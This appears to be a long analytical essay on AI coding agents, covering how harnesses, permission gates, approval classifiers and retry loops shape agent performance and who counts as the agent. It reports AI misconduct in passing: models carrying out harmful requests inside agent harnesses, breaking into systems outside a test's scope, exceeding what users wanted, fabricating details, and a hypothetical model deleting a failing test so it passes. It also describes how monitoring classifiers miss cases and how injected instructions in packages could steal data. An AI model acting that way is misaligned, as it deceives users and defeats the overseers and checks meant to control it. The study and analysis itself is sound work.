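The recorded runs suggest a partial explanation. PI is a lean harness whose shell has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes leaves the run waiting for an observation. On two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in PI ended this way. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on most of its shell calls in PI, which matters much less in harnesses that already impose one.

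In another case, the model Kimi K3 completed its design for a payments task in OpenHands, then sent the same malformed edit four times. OpenHands ends runs that repeat the same failing action, so the run stopped with no code written. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. The failure required both Kimi's mistake and OpenHands' rule.

Li and colleagues counted one run of each task, so some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance. However, Claude's lead changes by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, and a rough calculation puts the standard error of that change at about 12. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even allowing for this being the most extreme contrast in the table. The results are therefore good evidence that Claude's relative performance depends on the harness, but weaker evidence that it is truly ahead in OpenHands, where it leads by only five tasks.

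### A model in its maker's own harness

In the same study, models did not always do best in the harness their own developer built. Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it by five tasks on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score with Codex.

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) found a case where a model did worse in its developer's own framework than in a plain ReAct loop. Their tasks involve simulated services such as email and course websites, and they can add information to these services without changing the task. With about 128,000 tokens of information, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of tasks in the plain loop and 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework.

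The framework lets a model start subagents. In some runs, the model started many of them to collect quiz details but didn't give them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself with much of its context already used up, and it eventually made up some of the details.

Another Anthropic product, which lets the model write a program that calls several tools and returns only the final result, raised the score to 49.3%. With their own version of this feature, Zeng and colleagues got 40.0%. They suspect that Anthropic's version is closer to what Claude used in training, but Anthropic hasn't published the details. With 75 task instances at this length, the fall in the Claude Agent framework amounts to five or six tasks, so it could be chance. The rise to 49.3% is about twice as large as that fall.

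### Comparing a swap with a rerun

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compares swapping the harness with rerunning the same system. It tests seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified.

On the 45 hardest bugs, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun without a swap. For each harness, the tasks that it alone passed were mostly different in the first and second runs. On a larger set of 445 bugs, two harnesses running the same model scored within 5 points of each other in eight of 12 comparisons. Of the three harnesses, Claude Code sends the most elaborate text at each step and mini-SWE-agent the least, and their scores differed by an average of 0.2 points.

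A few pairings did stand out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the larger set. Many of that model's responses had hit a length limit, and OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response is cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest bugs, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs. Averaging over models would mostly hide both effects.

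Liu and Han also show that small tests can establish little. An experiment with 45 tasks detects a true difference of about 12 points only about half the time. Gertler and colleagues cite a sixfold difference between two harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5 on a mobile programming benchmark, but with 50 tasks, that means one harness solved one task (2%) and the other solved six (12%).

More evidence against large harness effects comes from METR (2026). METR is a research organisation that estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It usually uses two general harnesses of its own, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions, rates them and carries out the best. Critics had suggested that commercial harnesses would give much better results.

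METR compared harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, drawing thousands of random resamples from its results to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples for Opus, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Preliminary evidence also suggested that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which would be another case of the best harness depending on the model.

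This is good evidence against the idea that commercial engineering always makes a large difference, at least for those two models. But METR only compared working harnesses with each other, so the result doesn't show that harnesses are unimportant. The tasks also ran without a user, while Codex and Claude Code are products for people who check in on the work. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex still offered to save its changes to version control if the user wanted.

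### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

If better models steadily needed less from their harnesses, the case for the combination would apply only to a passing stage. Results so far are mixed on whether they do.

The largest effects appear with very small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models that run on a laptop. A model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 in it and 0.271 in the best of three other harnesses. In those three, 53 of the model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although each had a budget of at least 90 minutes. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks, so the gap may overstate the harness's advantage. They also ran a more careful test on tasks that had played no part in the design. Switching off five of the checks that Mingbird makes before accepting that a task is finished lowered the score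 by 0.152.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered a prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness, then tested five models in three harnesses on questions that need web searches and files. The prediction failed. The harness's effect varied by model, but Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between harnesses on the harder questions, at 28 points. That figure excludes attempts that hit a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct harness also had a different web tool from the other two, so the gap may not come from the design of the loop.

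The definition of success can also affect whether stronger models appear less sensitive to the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 0.8, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.73). When only full marks counted as a pass, the correlation was +0.16.

Code can also help a strong model act on information it already has. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, a general agent based on Codex did worse on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games than an agent designed for them. The general agent already had instructions on when to reset a game, but moving that decision from the model to a short script closed about 34% to 60% of the gap.

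### Dividing the credit

Suppose a team tests a weak and a strong model in a plain and a rich harness, with enough runs to make chance negligible. These success rates are invented:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 30% |
| Strong model | 50% | 75% |

The rich harness adds 10 points with the weak model and 25 with the strong one. The interaction is the difference between those two gains:

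(75 − 50) − (30 − 20) = 15 points

If the two upgrades simply added up, the interaction would be zero and the best system would reach 60%.

The 15 points depend on measuring gains by subtraction. The rich harness multiplies either model's success rate by 1.5, so there is no interaction when gains are measured as ratios. A reversal is harder to dismiss, because if Claude really does better than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and worse in PI, no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can remove the interaction.

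The best system scores 55 points higher than the worst. How much of that gain comes from the model depends on whether the team upgrades the model or the harness first.

| Order | Gain from the model | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 30 | 25 |
| Harness first | 45 | 10 |
| Average | 37.5 | 17.5 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint gain among contributors. They always add up to the whole gain, and they give both orders equal weight.

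These shares depend on the starting point. On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues report that Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.68 in OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14 and 52.48. Moving from Qwen in mini-SWE-agent to DeepSeek in OpenCode gains 9.60 points. Dividing that gain in the same way gives 1.53 points to the model and 8.07 to the harness. The model's share is small because the two models are about equally good, and a comparison with a much weaker model would probably have increased it.

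The baseline could also be a system with neither a model nor a harness. The success rate is zero if either is missing, so whichever part is added second gets credit for all 75 points of the best invented system. Averaging the two orders gives 37.5 points to each. This method gives equal shares to any two indispensable parts, such as a racing driver and a steering wheel.

Credit for performance therefore can't show where agency lies. Clearer error messages in the project's own code could raise the success rate and receive some of the credit, but they wouldn't become part of the agent. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, code that shortens the history received negative credit, yet it is as much a part of the harness as the tools that helped.

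Even if two models swap rank when the harness changes, that doesn't settle whether the agent is the model alone or the model and harness together. Someone who thinks the model is the agent can accept every result above and say that different agents suit different environments, just as some tennis players do better on clay and others on grass without the court being part of the player. The experiments support the claim that both parts matter, sometimes in ways that only the pairing explains, but the claim that the pair is the agent still rests on the argument about policies.

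### Predicting a harnessed model from a bare one

In many safety tests, researchers describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to what the same model does as part of an agent. They reject what they call "scaffold-generalization", the assumption that a model's responses to described situations carry over to real situations when it has a harness.

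They identify four differences, the first of which is the input. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its weights will be retired tomorrow and is asked whether it will secretly copy itself. A working agent would instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update, and would have to work out that the update would replace it.

The output also differs, because a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers, while an agent's behaviour consists of many small actions that may each look harmless. An agent also adjusts to feedback, which a single answer can't capture. Finally, the harness changes how the system works through a problem, for instance by prompting the model for a plan or supplying stored notes.

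The most relevant evidence concerns harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models usually refused such requests in chat but often carried them out inside an agent harness, even without a jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with browser agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misbehaving model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

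Harnesses can also change the results in the other direction. Gertler and colleagues describe a preliminary finding from OpenAI that its models' tendency to break into computer systems outside the scope of a test could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with a research set-up. The figure applies to one evaluation and combines the effects of the harness and the prompt.

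Some of the other evidence is less convincing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite tools and planning methods that greatly improve scores on factual questions and arithmetic puzzles. These results show that a harness can make a system more capable, but a more capable system might still behave exactly as one would predict from the bare model's answers.

By contrast, a study by Gringras, summarised by Starace, found that the harness had little effect on measured safety once the test format stayed the same. The study covered six leading models in four configurations, with 62,808 observations. Some apparent differences between models and agents may therefore come from comparing multiple-choice tests with open-ended ones. To check, one could give the same full set of emails and documents to a bare model that answers freely and to an agent with working tools. A difference between their results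 would be harder to attribute to the format.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as open. Their argument gives a strong practical reason to test the system that people will use, but less reason to deny that the model is the agent. People's answers to questionnaires also don't always match their behaviour, and that doesn't mean their agency lies in their surroundings.

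### Where the combination stops

The argument for the pair starts from the fact that a model's text changes nothing until a harness acts on it. But a harness's command also changes nothing until the operating system carries it out. By the same reasoning, only the model, harness and operating system together have a policy over changes to files. Further steps would add the tools, the project files and the user who answers when Codex offers to save its changes, until "the combination" includes everything that affects the run.

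Guo and colleagues prevent this by defining the goal and the environment as external to the agent, although both shape a particular run. This convention is reasonable, but it assumes that someone has already separated the harness from the environment. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, the small program that sends the agent's actions to a game counts as part of the agent. The same program could have come with the game and counted as part of the environment, and the runs would have been identical.

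Whether web access should count as part of a system's ability sometimes depends on the purpose of the test. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off the network because they wanted to know whether the systems could write a fix. An engineer who only wants the bug fixed would be better served by a system that can look up the fix.

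A more general rule would include whatever stays the same when the system moves to a new task. This rule includes the weights and the harness and excludes the files under repair. But it may also include the user, who often moves to the next task too, and it excludes a notes file that belongs to one project, even though the file serves as the system's memory there.

The argument for the weights suggests another rule, which would include only the parts that help select actions. It would include a user who picks which files to open, but not one who waits for the result, or an operating system that runs every valid command in the same way. But the mini-SWE-agent harness treats the model's commands in much the same way, so a rule strict enough to exclude the operating system could also exclude most of the harness and leave little more than the model.

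## How permissions change the answer

Many of the coding agents that people run on their own computers have a permission gate that checks tool calls before they run and blocks some of them. If the agent consists of whatever helps select actions, the gate is arguably part of it.

Some developers build the whole harness around this check. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a design in which the model only proposes actions and the host program, such as a code editor, authorises them.

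### Where the check sits

Developers have put the check at several points between the model and the effects of its tool calls.

| Design | Where the check sits | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted tool list | Before the model writes a call | There is nothing to refuse |
| Fixed rules | Between the call and its execution | The command never starts |
| Human approval | In the same place, while the harness waits | The command never starts |
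| Approval by another model | In the same place | The command never starts |
| Sandbox | In the operating system, while the command runs | The forbidden step fails, but earlier effects remain |
| Request for wider access | Before the command that needs the access | The limits stay as they were |

Prometheus limits which tools the model can use at each stage. Rombaut found that the model has five file tools when editing, but only a tool for running commands when verifying a fix.

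When the model writes a call, Gemini CLI looks up the tool and follows fixed rules to run the call, block it or ask the user. A sandbox acts later, after the harness has started the command, so a script might change a file in the project, as permitted, and then fail when it tries to write somewhere else. Five of the 13 agents Rombaut examined, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, run commands in a container, an isolated system with its own files. A destructive command can run to completion there, but it damages only what is inside the container.

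A sandbox may cover less than its users think. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test reached real systems, which showed that the limits enforced can differ from the ones designers intend.

When a tool call needs human approval, the harness pauses after reading the call and shows it to the user. In OpenCode, the user can allow the call once, always allow it, or reject it. Choosing "always allow" creates a fixed rule, so the user no longer takes part in later decisions of that kind.

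A second model can approve or block calls in the user's place. In Codex, a model called Guardian scores the risk of each call from 0 to 100, and the harness blocks anything above 80. In Claude Code's "auto mode", described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project go through without review. Most other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier model that labels them safe or unsafe. It first gives a one-word verdict, then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an unsafe call. It doesn't receive tool results either, because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

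The safety of a command like `python script.py` depends on what the script contains, so Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, lets its reviewing model open and search files before it decides, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The reviewer therefore runs a small loop of its own, in which the contents of one file can affect what it opens next.

Codex also has a `request_permissions` tool, which lets the model ask for wider sandbox access during a session. Rombaut writes that this makes permissions "a negotiable resource rather than a fixed constraint". Under Sutton and Barto's control rule, the gate is still outside the model, because the model can ask for access but cannot grant it. The answer would be different if the agent could rewrite its own permission settings at will, but Claude Code's auto mode has a default rule against this.

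### Three ways to stop a command

Suppose that, in the run with the failing tests, one test still fails on a query of three spaces. This time, instead of correcting `search.py`, the model writes `rm test_spaces.py`, which would delete the file containing that test. The harness has a rule that protects test files.

The harness could refuse and return a message such as "Permission denied", which the operating system might also have returned if the folder had been read-only. If the two contexts are identical, so are the model's probabilities for the next call. The gate then looks like part of the environment, in which some files cannot be deleted and the model has to reach its goal another way, perhaps by correcting `search.py` after all.

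Claude Code and Cursor both return refusals to the model. In auto mode, the refusal includes an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness hands the decision to the user. A disk error includes no such instruction and doesn't depend on what the user asked for. A fixed rule is therefore more like the environment than a reviewer is, because the reviewer weighs each command against the user's request.

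The harness could instead drop the call silently and return an empty result. The `rm` command normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the context would look the same as if the file were gone. The model might then wrongly tell the user that it had removed the test. If it ran pytest again, it would get the same report as before, "1 failed, 15 passed". The report would suggest that something had gone wrong but not what, since the file could also have been protected, restored or in a different folder.

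When the harness silently drops a tool call, the action never reaches the environment, but the context looks as if it did. The model still chose to delete the test, but the harness caused the false report to the user, because even a model with perfect judgement would have received the same misleading result.

Finally, the gate might rewrite the call, for example by replacing the deletion with an edit that removes the spaces from the query before the program checks it. The tests would then pass because of an edit the model had not proposed at that step. This case is partly hypothetical, since Claude Code and Cursor return refusals instead of altered calls. But the reviewer in Harness-Zero did correct a small model's responses before the harness ran them, although its purpose was to produce training data.

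The difference between refusing and rewriting shows up in the policy of the whole system. As before, let P(y | C(h); θ) be the probability that the model writes text y after the history h. Let G(a | y, h) be the probability that the gate lets action a happen when the model has written y. The probability of the action is then

π(a | h) = Σ P(y | C(h); θ) × G(a | y, h), summed over every text y

If the gate can only approve or refuse, G is zero unless a is the action that y asked for. No action can then be more likely than the model made it. A gate that rewrites calls doesn't have this limit. Suppose the model would delete the test in 30% of samples, correct `search.py` in 65% and do something else in 5%:

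| Result of this step | No gate (%) | Gate refuses deletions (%) | Gate replaces deletions with the correct edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test deleted | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| `search.py` corrected | 65 | 65 | 95 |
| Something else | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No action | 0 | 30 | 0 |

When the gate rewrites calls, it accounts for 30 of the 95 percentage points for the correct edit. Whatever does the rewriting, whether harness code, a person or another model, therefore helps determine the action.

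How much a gate contributes depends on how it changes the model's action. A gate that moved the test file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it would preserve most of what the model was trying to do, while one that supplied the correct edit would have solved the problem itself.

The limit on refusals applies only to a single step. Over a longer run, a reviewer with only a veto can also steer the result, because rejecting every edit except one in effect picks that edit.

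### The power to act and the power to choose

Taking away a permission reduces what a system can do. To decide whether it also removes agency, it helps to separate the power to act from the power to choose. The power to act is the range of effects a system can bring about. The power to choose is the ability to select among the available actions in pursuit of a goal and to revise the selection based on what happens. A person in a locked room has lost some power to act, but can still decide whether to read, sleep or telephone for help.

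AutoCodeRover is a read-only agent during its search phase. The model has eight tools, all of which search or read code, and it cannot edit a file or run a command. It has little power to act, but it still makes choices, because it can look for a function, read the result and decide where to look next, for up to 15 rounds.

On a strict reading, an agent that can only read files doesn't meet the loop criterion. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the agent's actions don't affect its environment and the loop is open. Yet someone who searches an archive for a lost letter is surely acting, even if they put every document back. The criterion should therefore also count actions that change only what the system observes next.

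Whether a restricted model still has agency depends on the goal. A read-only agent can find the cause of a failing test, but it cannot make the test pass unless someone else applies the edit. If the only remaining tool call were `pytest -q`, the model could only run the tests or stop, which leaves almost nothing to choose. Removing permissions usually just narrows the available actions, but removing enough of them can remove agency.

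Suppose a person has to approve every step, and approves all six tool calls the model made in the original run. The person and the model now share the power to act, because neither can change a file through the agent without the other. They share the power to choose much less equally, because the model selected each command from a vast number it could have written, while the person could only accept or reject it.

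Information theory gives a rough measure of this. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information. If a person approves 97% of requests, the average answer carries at most

−(0.97 × log₂ 0.97 + 0.03 × log₂ 0.03) ≈ 0.19 bits

This is an upper limit on how much the answers can depend on the commands. It doesn't measure how important the answers are, because even if refusals are rare, one could save a production database.

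The person may also have made other choices, such as setting the goal or approving a plan. According to UT Austin's slides, approving a plan and approving the result are separate decisions, and people may skim a plan because it sounds confident, then accept the result because they liked the plan. Someone who approves each command without checking the result may have exercised less control than the number of approvals suggests.

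A reviewer who would approve anything has the same effect in the formula as no gate at all. The reviewer could stop the run at any moment, but no longer chooses whether to, because their answer doesn't depend on the command.

A careful reviewer would approve six harmless commands, so a perfect record of approvals doesn't prove that a reviewer approves commands regardless of what they do. To find out, someone has to substitute a dangerous command and see whether the answer changes. This applies the test for observation sensitivity to the reviewer.

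### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

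So most of these testers behaved like the reviewer who approves everything when they reached that prompt. But they were working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic commissioned the study and also sells the product that did better.

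Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts wear people down, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more worried about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a software package might tell the agent that before running the tests it should download some files with a tool that secretly steals data. Willison doubts any version of auto mode could stop this. The reviewer can approve a command that looks routine without knowing what it will do.

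Anthropic has also published data on ordinary use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how supervision changes as users gain experience, and *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates who makes which decisions.

| Measurement in Claude Code | Result | Sample and period |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 97% | Not stated |
| Proposed plans rejected | 39% | Not stated |
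| Interactive sessions that start with prompts bypassed | 25% | June 2026, sample size not stated |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Users who joined after 19 September 2025, studied until early 2026 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% after around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | The same users |
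| Planning decisions made by the user | About 70% | About 400,000 interactive sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 |
| Execution decisions made by the user | About 20% | The same sessions |

Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve without thinking. Anthropic earlier reported 93%, but neither article describes its sample, so the difference isn't good evidence of a trend. People reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they do more of their choosing when the question is what the agent should do, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

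Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise, from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, they now step in after an action has taken effect, when it may already have done some damage. However, people who use Claude Code 750 times may have differed from other users from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

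The model can also hand a decision back to the user when no permission gate requires it. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. A Claude model assigned these reasons, so the percentages depend on how it interpreted the transcripts.

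Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. Most of the figures in the table therefore describe habits under the old default. Auto-review is also the default for new Cursor users. Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption, but give no sample size for either figure.

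Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These tests used an earlier version of the classifier than the study of 1,053 testers did, and 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate of the miss rate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without intending to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user chose the goal, but the model chose a means that needed the user's separate approval.

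The estimates of who makes which decisions point to the same division, with users making most of the decisions about what to do and Claude making most of the decisions about how to do it. The percentages are approximate because a model labelled the decisions from the transcripts and counted only those it considered meaningful. They also leave out runs without a user present. But they are a better measure of who chooses than approval rates, because a person can approve every command in a session without choosing any of them.

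## How retries change the answer

A coding agent often fails several times before it fixes a bug. This persistence may come from having a goal, as it presumably does when a cat that wants to get out scratches at the door, tries the window and goes back to the door. It may also come from the harness, since a few lines of code can call the model again after every failure, whether or not the model learns anything from the last one.

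### Seven kinds of retry

The word "retry" covers several different arrangements, and in most of them the model does not decide to continue.

| Retry | What detects the failure | What decides to continue | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resending a failed network request | Harness code | Harness code | The same context, with no mention of the failure |
| Asking again after a malformed tool call | The harness's parser | Harness code, usually up to a limit | The history, usually with an error message |
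| Returning test errors for repair | Tests that the harness runs | Harness code | The edited files and the errors |
| Refusing to let the model stop | Tests, another model or nothing at all | Harness code | The whole history and a message to continue |
| Sampling independent attempts | Tests, a vote or a reviewer, after the attempts | Harness code, often with a preset number | Nothing from one attempt to the next |
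| Tree search | A model or function that rates steps | Search code in the harness | The history of the chosen branch |
| The model trying something else | The model, from an observation | The model, by writing another tool call | The whole history, including the failed attempt |

Of the kinds of retry, resending a failed network request involves the model least. The harness waits a moment and sends the same context again, so the model's next response cannot take the failure into account.

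After a malformed tool call, mini-SWE-agent adds an error message to the history and calls the model again. A harness could instead discard the bad output and sample again from the same context, which would hardly change what the system chooses. If a fifth of the model's outputs are malformed, each valid call becomes 1.25 times as likely, but the relative odds of any two valid calls stay the same.

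A harness usually follows a simple rule when it returns test errors. Aider, for instance, returns them only a set number of times. *Veritas* (2026) describes a harness in which agents write verifiers, programs that check other agents' work. The harness tests each new verifier and sorts the result into one of four outcomes. If the verifier crashes or accepts a known wrong answer, the harness repeats the original instruction with the diagnosis attached, but only once.

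A harness can also act when the model tries to finish. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes harnesses that intercept the model's stop signal, run tests or visual checks, and return any failures for repair before the run can end.

In tree search, the harness can go back to an earlier step and try a different continuation. DARS-Agent does this by resetting its container and replaying every command up to the branching point, where a model chooses among several possible next actions. Moatless Tools keeps file changes in memory instead, so it can switch branches without replaying anything. It also scores each branch and records how often it has tried each one. The search code can therefore use the results of a failed branch, even though the next model call, which continues a different branch, receives no record of it.

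The model both recognises the failure and decides to continue only when it tries something else on its own. According to Rombaut, six of the nine agents whose model picks the steps rely on this kind of feedback within a single attempt. The other three add tree search or several complete attempts.

### What repetition alone can achieve

Suppose a model fixes a bug with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the harness has a perfect check that recognises a correct fix. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

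1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. Retries therefore raise the system's success rate from 30% to 83%, although the model is no better on the fifth attempt than on the first.

A check followed by a retry can make an acceptable action more likely, because each rejection gives the model another chance to produce one, whereas a permission gate that can only refuse an action cannot make any other action more likely at that step. Retries don't help if the model has zero probability of producing an acceptable action, however many attempts it gets.

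The formula applies to one task, and it can be badly wrong when someone applies it to an average over many tasks. Suppose 40% of tasks succeed 75% of the time and the rest never succeed. The average p is still 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, but the success rate over five attempts is

0.4 × (1 − 0.25⁵) ≈ 0.40

The remaining 60% of tasks would still fail after a thousand attempts.

Real results can be much closer to the second case. Engländer and colleagues ran each AppWorld task ten times with a planted solution. If every task had the same chance of success, the 44.2% single-attempt rate of the model trained on AppWorld would rise to 99.7% over ten attempts, but the measured rate was 65.8%. For the more broadly trained model, the single-attempt rate was 34.5%, and the ten-attempt rate was 69.0% rather than the expected 98.5%.

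To avoid this error, researchers estimate the benefit of repeated attempts separately for each task and then average the estimates. If c of n recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the chance that k runs drawn from the recorded ones include at least one success.

An imperfect check creates a different limit. If p is 0.3 and the check accepts every correct fix but also one wrong fix in ten, the first fix it accepts is correct with probability

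0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

More attempts make it more likely that the check will accept something, but they don't raise this figure.

Choosing among attempts by majority vote can give a worse result than checking each one. Suppose a model writes the correct patch 30% of the time and the same wrong patch 50% of the time. With 20 attempts, a perfect check would find a correct patch in 99.9% of cases, but a vote would usually choose the wrong one. Agentless and Prometheus both use votes. In Prometheus, the stronger model votes up to ten times on which candidate patch to submit, and voting stops early once one patch has an unbeatable lead.

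### Two systems that both keep going

Suppose two coding agents, a repeater and a learner, each get up to five attempts to fix a bug. The repeater's model never learns from errors, and its harness restarts it until the tests pass. It has a 30% chance of success on every attempt. The learner's model reads each error and decides for itself to try a different approach. Its chance of success is 20% on the first attempt and rises by five percentage points after each failure, to 40% on the fifth.

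The repeater solves 83% of bugs and the learner 84%. Someone who saw only the results would think they were almost the same system. Changing one thing at a time separates them:

| Change | Repeater | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 84% |
| Cut every error report down to the word "failed" | 83% | 67% |
| Remove the harness's rule for restarting the model | 30% | 84% |
| Block the usual fix but leave another possible | Near zero | Depends on what the errors reveal |

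Cutting the reports tests observation sensitivity over several attempts. It reduces the learner's chance of success to 20% on every attempt, because the learner no longer finds out what went wrong. Without the restart rule, the repeater stops after its first failure, so its persistence came from that rule. The learner carries on because its model writes another tool call.

Blocking the usual fix tests whether a system can reach the same goal by different means. A cat's behaviour suggests a goal mainly because the cat tries the window when the door won't open. If it only pushed at the door, the evidence would be weaker, as it is for a system that only repeats the same call.

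Ordinary logs are a poor substitute for these tests. In the earlier example, where 60% of tasks are impossible, the first attempt solves 30% of the tasks, the second solves 11% of those that remain, and the third solves 3% of those still left. The success rate falls only because the easier tasks have dropped out, not because the system gets worse with each failure. The same effect could hide learning between attempts.

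### Changing the error report

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) ran an experiment similar to the one with shortened reports. For each of 27 small Python tasks, they saved one wrong program and one correct one. They gave each program to a model five times with each type of report, each time asking for one revision, which could leave the code unchanged. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, both old and small by current standards. The counts below are out of 135.

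| Report given with the program | Wrong programs repaired: 7B / 14B | Correct programs broken: 7B / 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for this program, with details of any failures | 113 / 120 | 5 / 4 |
| No report | 97 / 126 | 0 / 10 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 105 / 119 | 2 / 17 |
| Old failure report from the wrong program | not tested | 12 / 34 |

The larger model repaired slightly more programs without a report than with one, though the difference may be due to chance. It could evidently find most of these faults by reading the code. In an ordinary loop, it would receive an error, write a correct fix and appear to have learned from the error, even though it would probably have written the fix anyway. The smaller model did better when given the test results, but none of Gao and colleagues' six planned comparisons for it was statistically significant.

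The larger model did respond to what the reports contained. An old failure report led it to break 34 correct programs, compared with four when the report was current, a significant difference. In one task, a cipher program was supposed to shift each letter by four places, and an earlier version had shifted it by 12. Given the old report, the smaller model changed the correct four back to 12 in all five runs.

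The larger model was therefore sensitive to its observations under the earlier definition, but they did not measurably help it repair wrong programs. The old reports also show how a harness can turn a responsive model into an unreliable system, since a model that ignored errors would have left the cipher program alone.

### Repetition in failed runs

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied what agents do when they keep failing. In 40 recorded runs from each of three coding agents, they labelled how each thought, action and result related to the next. An action counted as a repetition if it did the same thing as the one before it, and a result had "no influence" if the next action did not reflect it.

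| Agent | Repeated actions: failed / successful runs (%) | Results with no influence on the next action: failed / successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 11.3 / 5.3 | 6.5 / 0.9 |
| OpenHands | 1.3 / 0.5 | 5.3 / 2.7 |
| AutoCodeRover | 7.3 / 0.0 | 27.2 / 21.7 |

RepairAgent is the closest of the three to the repeater. Its harness requires a test after every proposed fix and keeps going until it finds a fix or reaches 40 steps. Failed runs averaged 40 steps, and successful runs averaged 22. In the failed runs, the agent often proposed one fix after another, and in its written thoughts it repeated that the last fix had failed but didn't explain why. The harness kept the run going, but the model, GPT-3.5, often had nothing new to try.

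Even so, most results in RepairAgent's failed runs did influence the next action. The study can't show that repetition caused the failures, because harder bugs lead to longer runs, and an agent that has already tried its best options is more likely to repeat itself. Comparisons between agents are even weaker, because only about ten of each agent's 40 runs succeeded and the agents used different models.

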